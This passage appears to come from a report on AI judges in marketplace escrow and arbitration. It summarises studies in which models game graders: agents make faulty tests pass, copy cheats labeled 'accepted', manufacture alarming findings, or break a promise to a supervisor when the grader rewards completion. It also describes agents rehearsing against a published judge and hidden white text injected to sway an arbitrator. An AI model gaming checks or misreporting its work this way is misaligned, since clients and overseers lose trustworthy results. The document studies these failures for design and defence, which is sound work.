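Limits and fees apply only to official submissions. If the judge's model and prompt are public and fixed, the developer's agent can run its own copy of the judge and submit only a version that has already passed. At 5 cents per run, 50 test runs cost $2.50 and leave no record in the marketplace. Testing 200 versions would cost $10 and raise the chance of finding a passing one to 98%.

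How much this helps depends on why the judge makes mistakes. If its errors are random from run to run, a page that passed in private still has only a 2% chance of being approved in the official run. If it always returns the same verdict on the same input, a page that passed in private will also pass officially, even under a rule of one submission per job. Reproducible judges like those Gensyn favors are therefore the easiest to rehearse against.

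Honest sellers also benefit from testing their work on the judge. A developer who does so before the deadline may discover that the page breaks on a phone and fix it. Keeping the judge secret would prevent this and remove the advance notice and checkable rulings that Hall and Gensyn value. It would also let a platform quietly change the prompt to favor its best customers. Secrecy may not even stop determined cheats, who can practice on similar models or infer how the hidden judge decides from a few hundred verdicts.

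A better compromise is to publish the model and the criteria but conceal the particular tests. The contract could require the page to take card payments on common phones, and the evaluator could choose the phones and the test purchases in advance. Publishing a hash of the tests before work starts, and the tests themselves after the ruling, would prove that nobody changed them. Someone has to write new tests for each job, which is hard to justify for $5. An honest developer could also fail a test based on a stricter reading of the terms than they expected, so the tests should cover only what the contract requires. For a research summary there may be nothing to test, so the model would have to judge text that the seller has already tried out on the same model.

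### Training on approvals

An owner with many past verdicts can train the agent on them so that it needs fewer attempts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a similar process with two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, that wrote sales pitches for electronics. For each product, a model wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

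The study's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama's training. The 14.0% rise is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% in the share of pitches that misrepresented the product, or about three more per 1,000. The version with the 6.3% sales gain raised that share only to 2.41%. Under the simpler version of the training, Qwen's share rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, although its pitches won hardly any more often than before.

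The effect on honesty was small, but it appeared even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to what sells. The experiment differs from a paid dispute because the customers chose a pitch before buying anything, so nobody received a product, complained about it or asked for a refund.

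*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) came closer, because it scored the work itself. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own. Under both, the investigator learned to cheat, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. An agent paid to find faults in a client's software could learn the same habit if the judge favored serious-sounding reports.

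Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. To keep false alarms rare, they also had to include models with nothing to find, which made up half of the training in the best version. A client buying fault reports could in the same way send out some programs it already knows are sound. It would have to pay honest sellers for those searches too, and hiring two sellers per program to allow a comparison would double the bill.

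Adding a second model to catch cheating may not solve the problem if the agent also trains on that model's verdicts. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that a monitor can catch cheating early in training but miss it later, because training reinforces whatever the monitor misses. Their alternative confines what a model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that the developer then removes. It worked in small models with simple monitors. But a marketplace can't make sellers use this method, and a seller who profits from wrong approvals has little reason to.

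### Models that side with the grader

Training may also make a model reward-seeking, meaning that it works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. This is more general than learning a trick that works on one judge. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking with the example of a model that could write code to produce the exact answers a test expects. If the model refrains only because it expects the grader to notice, it is seeking reward but not hacking. A seller's agent like this might deliver a working page if the judge is careful and a broken one if the judge is careless.

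In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to measure this tendency. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then followed its own grader's preference, the size of the difference between their styles showed how strongly the model favored graders over users. The researchers trained other pairs on documents in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

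The team applied this to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, averages the results over 14 coding evaluations. Later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

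Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences. The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. This suggests that the same marketplace agent could look trustworthy under one evaluator and cheat under another.

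It isn't clear how widely the result holds. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. Meinke, who worked on the original study, believes current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that every training run produces the tendency, but it provides little evidence about the larger commercial models.

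Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, may help explain the difference. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task instead of ten, it gets a hundredth of the practice on each, so a trick that works on only one has less chance to develop. Working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis, based on a toy mathematical model.

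A platform could switch between several models as judges so that sellers can't adapt to the quirks of one. If the prediction carries over to marketplaces, which nobody has tested, switching would weed out narrow tricks but favor agents that are good at recognizing a judge and adjusting to it. Drawing the judge at random after submission would help, since the agent would then have to satisfy all of them at once. Changing judges also makes honest sellers' income less predictable. If one judge approves 95% of good pages and another 85%, two developers who deliver equally good work face different odds of getting paid.

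None of the models in these studies was selling anything. Højmark and colleagues also changed the model's beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in its prompt or suspect it is being tested. When a contract names its evaluator, the seller's agent learns this from its prompt, so the effect could be smaller than in the experiment.

### Copying work that passed

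When a marketplace publishes its completed jobs, every seller can see what the judge has accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on what agents do with such a record. The experiments involved 20,111 agents running six commercial models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases by making the faulty test pass. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labeled "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4%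 of those who saw only honest work.

The team's instructions had an effect even before anyone had cheated. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with four of 68 team members whose instructions lacked that sentence. Any contract with automatic payment has to include a similar statement, because the seller needs to know what triggers the payment.

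Agents still copied cheats that had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Other agents could still learn from the code how to pass a test that honest work couldn't pass.

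Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each and let every agent see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The habit did not always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents started a new problem within the same conversation, and 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each job may therefore be an easy precaution for an owner who wants an honest agent.

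Choosing a different model may work better. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

Vaid's experiment resembles automatic payment more than the others do, because a program accepted or rejected the work and other agents could see the result. But acceptance brought no money, and honest work could never pass. In a marketplace with sound tests, agents would have an honest way to get paid, so they might copy less. The experiment is closest to a contract with a mistaken requirement, such as a test purchase that uses an expired card. Such a contract would pay only developers who cheat, so a developer who reports the mistake should be able to get the requirement corrected or be paid for the work already done.

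### The agents that clients hire again

Agents can spread through a market without copying or learning. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes customers who give the next job to whichever instance of a model completed the last one, and platforms that cut off an instance for breaking a rule. If customers choose agents by approval record, selection favors any trait that makes approval more likely, including traits worthless to the customer.

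Small differences in approval rates compound. Suppose 20% of agents write confident delivery notes, and the judge approves 90% of their jobs but only 80% of equally good jobs with plain notes. If the approved agents share all the work after each round, the confident agents' share rises to 22% after one round, 45% after ten and 72% after twenty. This happens without any owner asking for more confidence, and the pages buyers receive are no better.

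*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated a similar effect during training. The researchers gave some outputs a trait that correlated with quality but played no part in the reward. The trait's frequency changed as predicted by the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait that no output displayed could not spread, so a marketplace that spots a new trick early has a chance to remove it.

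In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a market simulated by Microsoft, language-model agents for customers searched for restaurants and contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an offer. The customers' agents so often took the first proposal that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A business that kept whichever agent won the most orders would probably end up with the fastest one. The simulation ended with the payment, so it is further from a dispute than Vaid's. Bansal and colleagues mention refunds and reviews only as features that others could add.

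### Random audits by people

People can check a random sample of approved jobs and take back the payment, plus a bond, if the work is bad. This is much better at catching repeated fraud than a single fraud. If they audit one job in ten, an agent with one bad job escapes 90% of the time, but an agent with 50 bad jobs has only a 0.5% chance of escaping every audit.

At the earlier estimate of $13 per review, auditing one job in ten costs $1.30 per job, which is negligible for a $10,000 page but more than a quarter of the price of a $5 list of addresses. Auditing one in 100 costs 13 cents per job. At that rate, an agent that submits 50 bad jobs has a 39% chance of having at least one of them audited, and an agent that submits 200 has an 87% chance. On average it would collect payment for about 100 bad jobs, or $500, before an auditor caught it. The bond should cover that amount, but $500 is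 a lot for an honest seller who earns $1 a job. The platform could let new sellers build up the bond from their earnings, but it would have to audit them more often until they had done so.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly condemn 2% of good work, an honest seller with 20 audited jobs has a 33% chance of at least one false finding, so taking the whole bond after one finding would be harsh. Waiting for a second finding is fairer but gives a dishonest seller more time to cheat.

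Audits may also change a reward-seeking agent's behavior before they catch anything, as in Meinke's example of a model that expects the grader to notice. This works only where the agent expects an audit. If a platform never audited jobs under $10, its sellers' agents would soon learn that those jobs aren't checked.

### Waiting before paying

Holding the money for 30 days gives the client time to discover that card payments fail. If the selling agent's owner trains it on final payments, the delay also improves the training data, which will contain fewer false approvals.

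The wait costs honest sellers money. At 12% annual interest, a 30-day delay on $10,000 costs about $99. A seller who completes ten $5 jobs a day, at a cost of $4 each, would spend $1,200 before the first payment arrived. The delay also gives dishonest clients a month to use the work and invent a complaint, so the contract should require evidence of a fault before it extends the hold.

Vaid's results suggest a cheaper measure for small jobs. After an honest team member warned them and named the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% did when the record labeled it "accepted". A marketplace could pay the seller immediately but keep the work out of the public record until the period for audits and complaints ended. This wouldn't recover the money from the first bad job, but other sellers' agents would have less chance to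 copy it. Honest sellers would get their money on time, though new ones would wait longer for a public record that helps them find clients.

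## The AAA's AI arbitrator and the courts' limits on machine-made awards

A marketplace can audit a seller's work and take a bond, but it can't recover money that the seller has already moved elsewhere. Only a court can order the seller to pay it back, and how closely the court reviews the ruling against the seller depends on the kind of ruling. Courts defer most to an arbitral award, the decision of a private judge both parties agreed to accept. They enforce awards much as they enforce their own judgments, and the loser has few ways to challenge one.

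The American Arbitration Association (AAA) received 580,000 cases in 2025, according to its publication *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. In November 2025, it became the first major arbitration body to have an AI system draft awards, which a person still signs.

### From submissions to a signed award

In 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) limited its AI arbitrator to construction disputes with two parties and no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). The service now also covers commercial cases, according to the association's current page, *AI Arbitrator*. The client and developer of the $10,000 booking page could therefore use it if both agreed and the documents were enough to decide the case. If either refuses, the dispute goes through the AAA's traditional process.

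The parties first submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarizes these, and each party can correct the summary of its own material. The system then writes an overview of the case with a timeline and a list of issues. The parties can comment on this overview, but they see nothing more until the award is issued. The system analyzes each issue and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator edits the analysis, revises the draft and issues the final version.

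The parties' check can catch errors in the system's summary, but not in its later reasoning. If the summary leaves out the requirement that the page work on a phone, the client can point this out. But if the system later reasons that one working phone is enough, the client learns of it only from the signed award, when it is too late to object. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2026), three lawyers at Winston & Strawn accept withholding the reasoning until the award in simple cases, but think complex ones may call for disclosing the draft.

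The AAA trained the system on its own construction awards and expert-labeled examples. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) reports more than 1,500 awards, while two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) report about 1,400 documents-only cases. Another lawyer told Mealey's that a collection of past awards can carry old biases into new decisions. These accounts describe the construction service, so a commercial user should ask what the newer version was trained on.

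### Claimed savings and the first award

The AAA claims that the service is 20–25% faster than its ordinary documents-only process and 35–45% cheaper. It has also projected that an award will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). Comparing the low ends of those ranges and then the high ends, that would cut the time by 40–50%, about twice the 20–25% claimed, so either the first figure is cautious or the projection is optimistic.

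Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, so the savings cannot have come from finished cases. Akin attributes them to trials. One reason for the slow start is that both sides must agree, and a party that expects to lose has little reason to want a faster decision. The narrow scope is another, but the training cases came from a two-year period, which suggests around 700 eligible disputes a year. At that rate, more than 200 would have come in by March.

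The AAA has since extended the service to commercial disputes, but its page doesn't give the number of cases or awards, or how often arbitrators changed a draft. The last figure would be the most useful. If the system favors the wrong party in ten drafts out of 100, an arbitrator who catches seven of these leaves three wrong awards, while one who signs everything leaves ten. A low rate of corrections could mean either good drafts or lazy arbitrators. The AAA could find out which by giving its arbitrators some drafts with planted errors.

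Two lawyers at McDermott Will & Emery told Mealey's that an arbitrator who relies on the draft without studying the evidence will miss errors, but one who studies all of it may save little time. The AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to keep complete control over the decision, which suggests they should study all the evidence. The time savings therefore have to come from clerical work such as sorting exhibits and writing up the facts.

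The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding outcome based only on that party's submission. A developer with a weak case might use it and then settle. A developer could also test several versions of the same argument and file the one that does best, like the sellers' agents that rehearse against a published judge. Two lawyers at Reed Smith expect parties to build "shadow" models that imitate the arbitrator so they can test arguments this way, which would favor whoever can afford the best imitation.

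### An award with invented authorities

The first known court decision to set aside an award over an arbitrator's use of AI is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), by Justice Martin Sheehan. The arbitrator was a human, Michel Jeanniot, whom the parties had picked from a list of ten, and the case did not involve the AAA's system.

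A care home, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for August 2019 to July 2022. Their agreement required a party to give written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the association representing the care home sent the notice in August 2024. After a half-day hearing, Jeanniot dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the notice was late.

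In his award, he supported this with an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four did not exist. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. These five were the only authorities he cited in his own reasoning, and the rest appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments.

The care home and the association first argued that a 90-day limit was illegal because Quebec law doesn't let a contract change the period for bringing a lawsuit. Sheehan rejected this argument because a Quebec court can't annul an award for an error of law, and because the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar clause requiring notice within 120 days.

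They won on their second argument, that the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure. The authority replied that the use of AI is not among the legal grounds for annulment. Sheehan agreed but held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide the case and write the reasons. Because every legal source cited was fictitious, he concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his role and failed to review the result. Sheehan didn't require expert evidence that AI had written anything.

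Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes a different account that Jeanniot gave to Global Arbitration Review. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is right, the tool supplied false support for a decision that a person had already made. The judgment doesn't discuss this explanation, but it says that someone who tries to justify a first impression sometimes discovers that it was wrong. The order of events might therefore not matter much, since reading real cases might have changed Jeanniot's mind.

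Sheehan accepted some uses of AI in arbitration, comparing them to the help of a research assistant or clerk. He added that an award might survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or concerned a lesser point. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and there is no sign of an appeal. The new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again by citing the real decision on notice clauses, or follow another arbitrator who reached the opposite result in a similar dispute.

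The invented citations made this case easy to prove. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI without them. An arbitrator could let a model decide everything, run the citations through a checker and sign an award that looks normal. The decision gives arbitrators a much stronger reason to verify their sources than to do their own thinking.

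### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

John LaPaglia, who lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve, had raised a similar complaint a year earlier. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, an article from the Silicon Valley arbitration group SVAMC, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award on 7 January 2025, 15 days after the final briefs. That April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

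The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces parts of both sides' arguments. The award included claims that LaPaglia's lawyers said were not in the evidence, such as one about horror content on Roblox, a games platform for children. That objection deserved an answer. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote the paragraph containing the Roblox claim, and it answered that this seemed likely. Its opinion was poor evidence, because a language model has no record of who wrote a text and can only guess from the style.

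Valve pointed out that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had recently been sanctioned for filing AI-fabricated citations. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding any of this. Federal courts can hear a dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and LaPaglia's case didn't meet that threshold. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US statute on arbitration, doesn't by itself give federal courts the power to hear such petitions. There is no sign that LaPaglia appealed or filed again.

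The same threshold would keep the dispute over the $10,000 booking page out of federal court, along with most of the disputes that language-model judges are meant to handle. The loser would usually have to go to a state court. The exception is for lawsuits filed in federal court before the arbitration and paused there to allow it. The US Supreme Court held in 2026 that the same court can then confirm or cancel the award, according to the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026).

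### What a court can review

US courts can cancel an arbitration award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, but they don't retry the case and generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that he doubts a hallucinated citation would be enough on its own to cancel an award. Quebec's Superior Court noted that even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands in the province.

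English law allows a party to challenge an award for serious irregularity, but the party must also show substantial injustice. Mayer Brown explains that this means a realistic chance that the arbitrator would have decided differently without the irregularity. The Quebec award might have survived such a challenge, since a real precedent supported the same result.

Under these limits, whether a court can cancel a wrong award depends on what caused the error. If an arbitrator misunderstands an honest test report and rules that a broken booking page works, that is a mistake on the merits, and the client has to accept it. Fraud is easier to challenge. In England, a party that deliberately deceives the arbitrator risks losing the award, although the other side needs strong evidence. Hidden white text telling the arbitrator to approve the work would be unusually good evidence. A court might therefore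 cancel an award obtained by prompt injection but uphold an equally wrong one that the same model reached unaided.

The client would still have to look for hidden text early. English law bars a party from raising an objection later if it could have discovered the grounds with reasonable diligence during the arbitration, and such a search takes minutes. A client who received the developer's files and never checked them might lose the right to object.

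### Whether an arbitrator must be human

The AAA's design mostly avoids this question because a person signs each award, but the question arises directly when a language model's verdict goes straight to an escrow contract.

Supporters of machine-only awards can point to the parties' freedom to choose. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. If the parties agreed to a machine, its award could arguably be enforceable. But Schmitz also said it is questionable whether an award is enforceable if no human signs off on it. The Reed Smith lawyers in Mealey's expect courts to eventually enforce clauses that entrust even judgments of fairness to AI-assisted decision-makers.

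Some other countries have settled by statute whether an arbitrator must be human. In France, only a natural person can serve, and the McDermott lawyers list the United Arab Emirates as another place that requires a human. Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award signed by a human arbitrator if AI had made the decision.

Much of the Quebec reasoning rests on the parties' right to the decision-maker they chose, and parties who chose a model would have no such complaint. The Mexican award that incorporated a Kleros vote was also easier to defend because the parties' clause required the arbitrator to obtain that vote. But Sheehan also worried about bias, discretion and public trust in a decision that seems to come from a machine, and the parties' consent doesn't remove those concerns.

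The winner of a cross-border dispute may need to rely on the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. Akin identifies two possible objections to enforcing a model's award. The treaty refers to awards "made by arbitrators", which a court might read as meaning people, and a court can refuse an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. Companies that want a model's ruling to be enforceable abroad should therefore have a human arbitrator properly review and sign it, and should avoid basing the arbitration in a country where their procedure would break the law.

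Some US states may also intervene. In January 2026 California's Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal statute, which overrides state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. But he can imagine states banning full automation or allowing it only under fairness and transparency conditions.

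### European rules on automated decisions

The European Union's AI Act allows AI in dispute resolution but classifies some uses as high-risk. These include systems that help a court interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. For alternative dispute resolution, the Act's preamble limits the classification to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

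According to Akin, most of the duties fall on the company that provides the system, which must manage risks, control the quality of the training data and make the system accurate and secure. The organization using the system must keep logs, report serious incidents and have people oversee the system. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which covers dispute resolution, and 2 August 2028, which covers AI built into regulated products.

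It is less clear whether the category covers an escrow judge. A marketplace that has a model weigh both sides' evidence and apply the contract is doing something very similar to arbitration, unlike a program that pays a farmer based on a temperature reading. Evaluators that approve work before anyone has complained fall between the two, and their operators could argue that no dispute existed yet.

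Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

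The rule protects individuals, not companies, so a freelance developer could invoke it but a web agency could not. Refusing someone $10,000 for finished work would probably count as a significant effect. An escrow contract that pays immediately, with no way to stop or reverse the payment, fits the rule poorly because the money is gone before a person reviews the verdict.

Adding a person who merely clicks "approve" may not exempt a system from the rule. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself count as a decision under the rule if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a model's draft ruling might also count if the person signing it nearly always follows it.

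### When the verdict is only a condition of payment

A contract can also use a model without making it an arbitrator. Two parties may agree that $10,000 becomes payable when a named model returns "delivered", just as an insurance policy might pay out when a weather station reports 100 degrees. The output is then a condition in the contract, and its legal effect comes from contract law.

| | Arbitral award | Payment condition |
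|---|---|---|
| What the parties agreed to | An arbitrator will decide their dispute | A certain output triggers payment |
| Must a human decide? | Yes in some countries, unsettled in others | Generally no, though data-protection and consumer law may apply |
| Collecting money that is not in escrow | A court enforces the award, often abroad too | The winner has to sue under the contract |
| What a court can examine | Mainly procedure, powers, bias and public policy | What the contract means, whether it is valid and whether each side performed |

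Whether the client owed the money depends largely on the contract's wording. If the contract makes payment due when the model returns "delivered", a court may find that the payment was correct even though the page was broken. The client could still sue the developer for defective work, because agreeing on when to pay doesn't usually mean giving up the right to a working page. If the contract instead makes payment due when the page works, and uses the model only to check, the client never owed money for the broken page, even if the model returned "delivered".

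The parties could also make the model's output conclusive, so neither can later dispute whether the page works. English law has long allowed something like this with human experts, such as an accountant who values a company's shares. A court is likely to be more skeptical if the client is a consumer who clicked through the terms, or if the model gives a different answer when run again.

Designers may therefore have to choose between finality and simplicity. An award is hard to challenge and easy to enforce, but it requires a proper arbitration and, in some countries, a human arbitrator. A payment condition requires neither, but it lets the loser argue the whole case again in court. Automatic payment makes a payment condition more attractive to the winner, who gets the money without needing a court to enforce the decision.

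### Winning in court after the payment

After an automatic payment, the loser has to sue to recover the money, and the Quebec case shows how late a court can rule. Jeanniot issued his award on 8 August 2025, the losing side challenged it in court on 5 and 6 November, and Sheehan annulled it on 22 April 2026. An escrow contract that held the money for 30 days after the award would have paid out two months before the challenge and more than seven months before the judgment. No money had moved in the actual case, because the award dismissed the claim.

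Annulling an award also leaves open who should have the money. Sheehan sent the parties to a new arbitrator, and a client who had already paid would have needed that second arbitrator to order a refund.

Suppose a client who wrongly lost $10,000 has a 70% chance of overturning the ruling, at a legal cost of $3,000 that they can't recover. If the money is still in escrow, a challenge is worth $7,000 minus $3,000, or $4,000. If the developer has already received the money and the client has only a one-in-three chance of collecting after a win, the challenge is worth about $2,333 minus $3,000, a loss of $667. In that case, the client would do better to accept the wrong ruling, even though they would probably win.

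Suing someone else is unlikely to help. The AAA's rules exclude liability for its arbitrators, and a model's supplier will probably disclaim responsibility in its terms of use. The AAA has also started a panel of arbitrators for smart-contract disputes (*AAA Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026). These arbitrators can order the developer to repay the client, but they can't reverse a blockchain transfer unless the contract's code allows it.

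The escrow contract could instead stay locked for as long as the loser has the right to sue, and longer if the loser proves they have sued, much as registrars leave a domain name in place. Losers in Quebec have three months to seek annulment. At 12% annual interest, holding $10,000 for 90 days costs the winner about $296, which may be acceptable for a large job but makes no sense for a $5 one. Someone also has to confirm to the contract that a lawsuit exists and report how it ended. That person could be bribed or deceived too, so the code should let them extend the hold but not choose who receives the money until the court has ruled. A bond covering the winner's lost interest would discourage losers from suing just to delay payment.
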